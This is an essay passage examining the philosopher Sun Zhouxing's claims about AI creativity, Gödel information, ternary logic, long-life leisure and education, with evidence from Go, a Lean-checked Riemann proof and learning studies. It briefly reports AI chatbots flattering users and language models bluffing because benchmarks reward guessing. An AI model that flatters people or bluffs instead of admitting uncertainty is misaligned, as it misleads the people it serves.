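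That technical premise held for about a year, until Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once in 2024, roughly enough for *War and Peace*. The claim about copying has not held up in general either. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from only the rules and games against itself, then won by a hundred games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

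The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on the day Sun met Su, is even stronger evidence. Bernhard Riemann put forward the hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, in 1859. Levent Alpöge and Claude had no accepted proof to copy, and their proof is plainly creative work by Boden's standard. Sun does not discuss it in the interview, although it supports his case better than move 37 does.

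It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to the machine. Alpöge guided the approach until, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Riemann posed the question, so the proof is little evidence about whether AI can find a question worth asking. It also doesn't show whether Claude experienced anything.

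The proof helps address Sun's doubt about whether humans can legitimately judge something tens of thousands of times more powerful than they are. At 17 million lines, it was too long for anyone to read carefully. But it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Judging a result can be far easier than producing it. For example, a beginner at Go can count the score of a game between masters. If Sun's doubt were sound, it would also count against his own verdict that AI is creative.

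A machine can move beyond common opinion when a score or a proof checker such as Lean decides what is right, as it did in Go and mathematics. Paintings have no such check, and a machine judged by human raters tends to learn what they like. Xu also complained that ChatGPT flatters its users, and in April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update that flattered them too much. Xu's criticism is therefore still a good one for art, taste and politics, the subjects in which Sun most wants originality.

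Wang Defeng (2026) makes a different objection in *Don't Let AI Take Away Our Felt Understanding, Intuition and Decisions*, a talk to business people published five days before the Riemann proof. He argues that AI has only reasoned and has never thought. In his view, AI answers questions, which arise when somebody lacks information, while thinking starts with a problem, which arises when something blocks a person's activity. In his example, he reaches for the small knife on his key ring to cut some paper and finds it missing. He notices only then that what matters about a knife is its sharpness, and he uses a ruler instead. The example closely follows Heidegger's account in *Being and Time* of how people notice a tool only when it is broken or missing.

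AI agents now routinely replace missing tools, so being blocked cannot be what separates humans from them. Wang offers a better criterion in the same talk, that a problem hurts the person who has it. He says people find the sore point by intuition, understand it by living through it, and then decide what to do. He ranks *xingling* above reason. This Chinese word refers to a mixture of imagination, intuition and insight into the general through the particular, which he considers the source of all creation. He says his own training in logic left him unable to write poems.

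The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it hard to maintain that all creation needs *xingling*, unless Claude has it. But a mathematical problem does not hurt the way a failing marriage does. Wang can still claim that nothing matters to a machine without claiming that it can produce nothing new.

### Gödel information

Sun reaches a similar limit from neuroscience. In the Fudan lecture that Sun, Li and Wang summarise, he asked what AI's "last remainder" might be and answered with Gödel information, by which he means continuous and biochemical processes that resist digitisation. This kind of information belongs to lived experience. He finds it in art, philosophy and non-technical knowledge, and considers it the best defence of natural humans that science has produced.

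The term comes from Miguel Nicolelis, a Brazilian neuroscientist who pioneered links between brains and machines. He devoted a chapter of *The True Creator of Everything* (2020) to it, but the argument goes back to *The Relativistic Brain* (2015), which he wrote with the mathematician Ronald Cicurel. According to the blog post *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* (2016), Shannon information consists of symbols without meaning, while Gödel information can carry meaning. Neurons fire in separate pulses, rather like a digital machine, but together they also produce electromagnetic fields, with bundles of nerve fibres acting as coils. These fields vary continuously and act back on the neurons. The theory holds that the fields give rise to the mind, and that nobody can extract the information and run it on a computer because it is part of the tissue.

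In The Mind of the Universe's *Miguel Nicolelis*, Nicolelis says of digital processes, "They can approximate, but they cannot emulate." Claude Shannon's sampling theorem is the obvious objection. If a signal contains no frequency above B cycles per second, measurements taken more than 2B times a second determine the whole curve, including the stretches between measurements. Compact discs rely on this theorem. They use 44,100 measurements a second, which is enough because human hearing stops at about 20,000 cycles per second.

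The brain is noisy, as the University of Washington's *Animal brains and information* points out, so its continuous signals carry only a finite amount of information. Nicolelis could object that a computer must round off the endless decimals of each exact measurement, but noise drowns out the later decimals anyway. Shannon showed that a noisy channel carries at most B × log₂(1 + S) bits per second, where B is the bandwidth and S is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. With a bandwidth of 1,000 cycles per second and a signal a hundred times stronger than the noise, the limit is about 6,700 bits per second.

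The theorem is about recording a signal, whereas simulating a brain means calculating what happens next. Computers do this in small steps, and smaller steps usually give smaller errors. Engineers routinely simulate electromagnetic fields when they design antennas, so the brain's fields don't make it impossible to simulate. In a system as sensitive as the weather, even tiny errors grow until the simulation departs from the original. Nicolelis emphasizes this, and told Kathleen Miles in a 2015 interview that nobody can predict what he will search for tomorrow. But a machine does not have to predict what Nicolelis will do in order to think, just as a twin of his would not have to.

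Mathematics offers him some support. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found a wave that starts in a state a computer can calculate but later reaches one it cannot. However, their example depends on an infinitely precise starting state, and nobody has found anything like it in living tissue. According to Danaylov's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* (2015), Cicurel and Nicolelis offered 23 predictions that others could use to refute their theory. Pacífico and Dantas (2023) admire the book but thought the theory needed extensive experiments.

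The appeal to Kurt Gödel is weaker. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Nicolelis concludes that mathematicians need intuition, which a computer will never produce. But to know that such a statement is true, a person must know that the rules are consistent, and people have no infallible way of knowing that. Gödel left open whether the mind surpasses every machine. Nicolelis also predicted to Miles that computers would write without metaphor or irony, but current chatbots can use both.

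Part of the idea still holds. Brette argues in *On the notion of information in neuroscience* that Shannon's concept fits the brain badly, because it requires someone to decode the message and the brain contains no such observer. Meaning may well depend on how a living body deals with its surroundings. Experience may also need the actual fields, just as getting wet requires an actual storm and not a simulated one. In that case, a perfect simulation of a painter would produce the same pictures without feeling anything.

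This is the best way for Sun to reconcile his claim that AI will surpass humans in body and intellect with his claim that something stays out of its reach. AI surpasses people at everything they can do, but only people know what doing it is like. These claims are compatible because a machine can do a task better than a person without experiencing it, as a crane does when it lifts more than a porter can.

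This means that Gödel information no longer protects art and philosophy as Sun hoped, because a poem is a string of characters, and so is every volume of his Heidegger edition. Sun himself told Su that writing, images and sound have all gone digital, leaving only one medium. AI still cannot take over a person's experience of painting or reading, which will comfort the painter Sun Yao but will not help him sell his work.

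It is also hard to reconcile with the argument from feedback. If AI is self-conscious because it monitors its own behaviour, Sun has little reason to deny that it has lived experience. He was wrong to define self-consciousness as feedback if AI lacks such experience. He made the two arguments within five months, and admitted to Su that he had not thought through the question of AI's consciousness.

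## What Sun asks of philosophy and education

At the opening of Sun Yao's exhibition in November 2026, Sun said that if digital systems can express everything, the art trade is "over". He wants people in the humanities to defend their subjects by finding out what machines cannot digitise or compute. He told Su that, besides Gödel information, AI still cannot replace human emotion, experience of life and the memories the body keeps.

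This is a risky way to defend a subject, because philosophers have to start again whenever AI learns to do what they had reserved for people. Sun Xiangchen, Jia Zihan and Zhang Qi (2026), in *Philosophical AI*, observe that this has happened repeatedly, with intuition after AlphaGo and with artistic creation after image generators. They add that philosophers could once draw a fairly stable line between humans and animals because neither changes much in a lifetime, whereas AI changes every year.

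Sun also wants the humanities to take up "designing ideas", which he says requires people to keep questioning and constructing. He gives no method, but his worry about who will provide for the unemployed suggests an example. The word "unemployed" implies that an adult would normally have a job. If hardly anyone did, people would need another idea of a respectable adult life. An AI could propose one, but it would be of little use until people chose to live by it.

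### Long life and boredom

Sun expects an "age of long life and boredom", in which people live much longer and machines do the work. He told Su that future philosophy and art will center on planning such lives, inventing new kinds of happiness and meeting spiritual needs.

There is some evidence that free time alone does not make people flourish. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed around 1930. The villagers had more time to read than ever and the library had stopped charging, but loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931. The villagers were also poor and had not chosen to stop working, so people with a secure income might do better. Cheng Lesong, who heads the philosophy department at Peking University, is doubtful even about ordinary leisure. In *Don't Live a "Second-Hand Life"* (2026), an interview for the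 Economic Observer, he says that people mostly spend the time a washing machine saves them watching short videos.

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that any plan would fail in a sufficiently long life. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973) he discusses a woman of 342 who has taken an elixir of life and become indifferent to everything, because everything that could happen to someone of her character already has happened. John Martin Fischer replied that some pleasures, such as music and good food, stay fresh if people space them out. Either way, Williams's argument hardly applies to a life of 120 years.

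Zhu Cheng, a philosopher at East China Normal University, is more optimistic. In *Walking with the Wise* (2026), The Paper's transcript of a forum at Shanghai University, he says that people could still enjoy exploring and thinking even if AI far surpassed them intellectually. Chess supports his view, since millions of people still play it even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997.

Sun also plans to write on "philosophical psychology", including counselling and therapy, because so many people now have mental health problems. Philosophers have offered counselling since Gerd Achenbach opened a practice in Germany in 1981. Albert Ellis, one of the founders of cognitive therapy, took from the Stoic Epictetus the idea that people are upset less by events than by what they think of them. Researchers have tested cognitive therapy in many controlled trials, but philosophical counselling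 in hardly any. A philosopher may well help a client who wonders what to live for without a job, but somebody with severe depression needs a doctor.

Researchers are testing chatbots in this field as well. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave some of 210 adults a chatbot therapist for four weeks and put the others on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average. Comparison with a waiting list is a weak test, but the result suggests that counselling may not be a secure alternative for philosophers who have lost their teaching work.

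### Philosophers who work with AI

Sun Xiangchen, a philosopher at Fudan University, would rather have philosophers help build AI than defend a boundary against it. He and his co-authors argue that developers need concepts from philosophy, and give the example of "temperature", a setting that controls how random a language model's output is.

The model gives each possible next word a score z and picks words with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If one word scores two points more than another, the model picks it about 7 times as often at T = 1, 55 times as often at T = 0.5, and less than 3 times as often at T = 2. Sun Xiangchen and his co-authors say that a philosopher needs high temperature to question a framework and low temperature to argue the case rigorously, but a single temperature setting cannot be both high and low at once. This describes philosophical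 work well, but engineers can have a model draft at a high temperature and check the draft at a low one, much as human philosophers often do.

The paper also reports an experiment in which Microsoft built one AI agent from Sun Xiangchen's writings and another from those of a well-known American philosopher of gender, and had them debate the individual and the family. Early versions kept repeating a few points. In the last version, Sun Xiangchen's agent used the phrase "a rooted freedom", which it had picked up online. He had not expected the phrase but thought it fitted his theory, and he found the agent's performance competent but not dazzling. The experiment is more a demonstration than a test, because he was judging an imitation of himself, both his co-authors worked for Microsoft, and the paper does not give the American philosopher's verdict.

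By November 2026 he thought the agent was nothing special, since anyone could make one. At the Shanghai forum he described a more promising exchange, in which teachers at a school of AI asked him what "good" means. They train language models and have to decide which answers to reward, so the question is practical for them. He also noted that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI now have posts for philosophers.

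This is work that someone could start sooner than Sun Zhouxing's call for philosophy and art to help rebuild the foundations of civilisation. But a philosopher employed by an AI company is badly placed to argue that the company should not build its next model. Sun Xiangchen calls "symbiosis" with AI perhaps the only way out, and so passes over the possibility that Sun Zhouxing leaves open with the words "unless we decide to stop it".

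### From binary to ternary

Sun's most specific proposal for those foundations is to replace binary with ternary. He told Su that binary thinking allows only yes or no, while people often need to answer "I don't know". He also said that binary is not naturally the best system and that its future should not be left to technical experts. The proposal fits his view that digital existence needs its own number system and logic because the habits of natural humans do not suit it. He promised to publish an article on the subject soon, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

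His wording leaves unclear what would change. He spoke to Su of *sanjinzhi*, counting in base three. In the Fudan lecture that Sun, Li and Wang summarise, the phrase was *sanyuanzhi*, a system of three elements, which need not involve numbers.

Ternary does have a small advantage as a number system. Suppose we measure the hardware needed to store a number by multiplying the number of digits by the number of states each digit can take. A million different values need 20 binary digits, because 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million, and the total is 20 × 2 = 40. They need 13 ternary digits, because 3¹² is only about 530,000, and the total is 13 × 3 = 39. For large numbers, the total in base r is proportional to r / ln r, which is about 5% lower for ternary than for binary and lower than for any other whole-number base.

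Some mathematicians are fond of balanced ternary, whose digits are −1, 0 and 1. It represents 5 as 9 − 3 − 1, and reversing every sign gives −5, so negative numbers need no special treatment. In *Three Begets All Things*, Wan Jingyou calls it the most beautiful of all number systems but grants that binary has an inherent advantage in electronic circuits.

Nikolay Brusentsov's team at Moscow State University built a computer on this principle, the Setun, in 1958, and a Soviet factory made about 50 of them. Brian Hayes explains in *Third Base* (2001) that the Setun stored each ternary digit in a pair of magnetic cores. The same pair could have held two binary digits, which have four combinations instead of three, so the design lost the saving. In *The trinary dream endures*, Sloan (2025) attributes the failure of ternary to binary's direct match with the "on" and "off" of an electric current,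 although engineers have to work hard to keep real currents clearly on or off.

None of this gives a computer a way to express doubt, because the middle digit of balanced ternary is zero, a definite number. For "I don't know", Sun needs a three-valued logic, such as the one the American logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. In Kleene's system, "true and unknown" is unknown, because the result depends on the unknown part. "False and unknown" is false, because one false part makes an "and" statement false. "True or unknown" is true, because one true part makes an "or" statement true.

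Programmers have used such a logic for decades in SQL, the standard language for databases, where a blank entry counts as unknown. SQL runs on binary machines, which can represent false, true and unknown as 00, 01 and 10. Ternary hardware therefore could not compute anything that existing computers cannot.

A third value is also a rather crude way to handle ignorance. Someone who tosses a coin without looking doesn't know whether it shows heads, but does know that it shows heads or not heads. Under Kleene's rules, "heads or not heads" is also "unknown". Probability gives a better answer, assigning one half to heads, one half to not heads, and 1 to "heads or not heads". It also distinguishes a doubt of 1% from a doubt of 50%. Language models already calculate probabilities for every word they produce, but a likely word can still be part of a false sentence.

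Sun Xiangchen and his co-authors go further and think that AI's probabilistic thinking breaks with the law of the excluded middle, the rule that a statement is either true or false. But ordinary probability theory keeps that rule, which is why the two halves in the coin example add up to 1. If a model assigns a claim a probability of 60%, this reflects uncertainty about whether the claim is true or false and doesn't require a third possibility.

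Sun's complaint about yes and no has more force when applied to how people grade answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most tests of AI award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses with a 10% chance of success therefore scores better on average than one that admits ignorance, so developers who chase high scores end up with models that bluff. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% confident. School examinations reward guessing in the same way, and in both cases changing the marking scheme is enough to remove the incentive.

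### Cognitive outsourcing and teaching

Sun thinks teaching has to change because machines now do so much of the reading and writing. According to Shangguan News's summary of his Fudan lecture, he said cognitive outsourcing greatly extends what people can do but carries a fatal danger, the shrinking of the human brain. He wants people to keep questioning, imagining and sensing what is coming.

The claim about shrinking is the weakest part of this. In 2021, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues used data from nearly a thousand skulls to argue that human brains became smaller about 3,000 years ago, perhaps because people had begun to rely on what others in their group knew. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data a year later and found no such change. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without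 help, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, and in the first session 15 of the 18 could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written. That suggests they were thinking less during the task, but it isn't evidence that they lost brain tissue.

There is much better evidence that students fail to gain skill. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues assigned nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice marks by 48%, and the one that gave hints raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books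 and notes, while pupils who had received hints did about as well as that group.

This supports a distinction that Wu Guosheng, a historian and philosopher of science at Tsinghua University, draws in *When AI Starts Thinking for You* (2026). He welcomes AI that explains a difficult problem, but says that students who let it do their homework miss the training the homework was meant to give. Cheng instead holds that people can safely leave gathering knowledge to AI, but not judging it. Cheng's distinction is harder to follow in practice, because people who have gathered no knowledge themselves often know too little to judge it.

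An obvious reply is that people have always outsourced thinking, above all to books. In *Cognitive offloading*, Lenz (2026) accepts that reading is a form of outsourcing, but he still worries about lost skills and notes that people often dismiss this worry by saying that humanity coped before. Unlike a book, AI can do a pupil's exercises, and the Turkish results justify his concern.

They also raise a problem for Sun's own ideas about teaching. He complained to Su that Chinese art students spend far too long on sketching and copying, which they still do in their third year of university. He wants them to learn how to express life today. Earlier in the same interview, Sun Yao had said that good ideas grow out of long reading and looking. If Sun Yao is right, schools that drop the tedious practice may leave their students with fewer ideas to design with.

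Sun's case for needing fewer teachers rests on the large enrolment in his online course, but enrolment doesn't show how many students finished. Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente found in 2019 that only about 3% of participants in Harvard and MIT's open online courses finished them. Sun's students may have finished at a higher rate, particularly if they took the course for credit.

AI tutors are a stronger reason to expect change than recorded lectures. Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) split 194 Harvard physics students into two groups. Each group learned one topic in class and another with an AI tutor, with the topics swapped between groups. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, usually in less time. But teachers had written the exercises and given the tutor worked solutions, and Harvard students are more motivated to study than most. On this evidence, schools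 could probably manage with fewer lecturers, but they would still need people to design lessons and notice which students have stopped working.

Sun is unsentimental about the loss of the old reading culture. In the interview that Robot Global News reposted, he cites survey data showing that more than 10% of university students read no printed book in a year, and he says that even farmers in remote areas now learn constantly from their phones. He concludes that algorithms have levelled people. They have levelled access to information, but equal access to answers did not help the pupils in the Turkish experiment when they took the exam.

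### Openness and letting be

Sun offers two pieces of advice for living between digital and embodied existence, which he says he gives mainly to himself. One is to stay open and put up with contradictions, because the world is already broken and full of conflict. The other is to relax, or "let be", and not want too much too urgently.

Both recall a speech Heidegger gave in his home town of Messkirch in 1955. He recommended *Gelassenheit*, usually translated as "releasement", a word he took from the medieval mystic Meister Eckhart. He said people should say yes to technical devices by using them, and no by refusing to let them lay claim to their users, so that people can put the devices down at any time. He paired this with "openness to the mystery", a readiness to admit that the meaning of technology remains hidden. He greatly feared that people would come to accept calculation as the only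 kind of thinking.

Sun's version is gentler and less demanding than Heidegger's. Heidegger wanted people to be open to a meaning they had not yet grasped, whereas Sun wants them to tolerate inconsistency, including their own. This is humane advice for somebody who cannot decide about gene editing, but it helps less with being unable to put down a phone, a problem Sun admits he has, because tolerating the contradiction does not change the habit.

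Cheng has a more practical method. He keeps his phone and computer away from where he reads and gradually lengthens the time between checks, without trying to disconnect completely.
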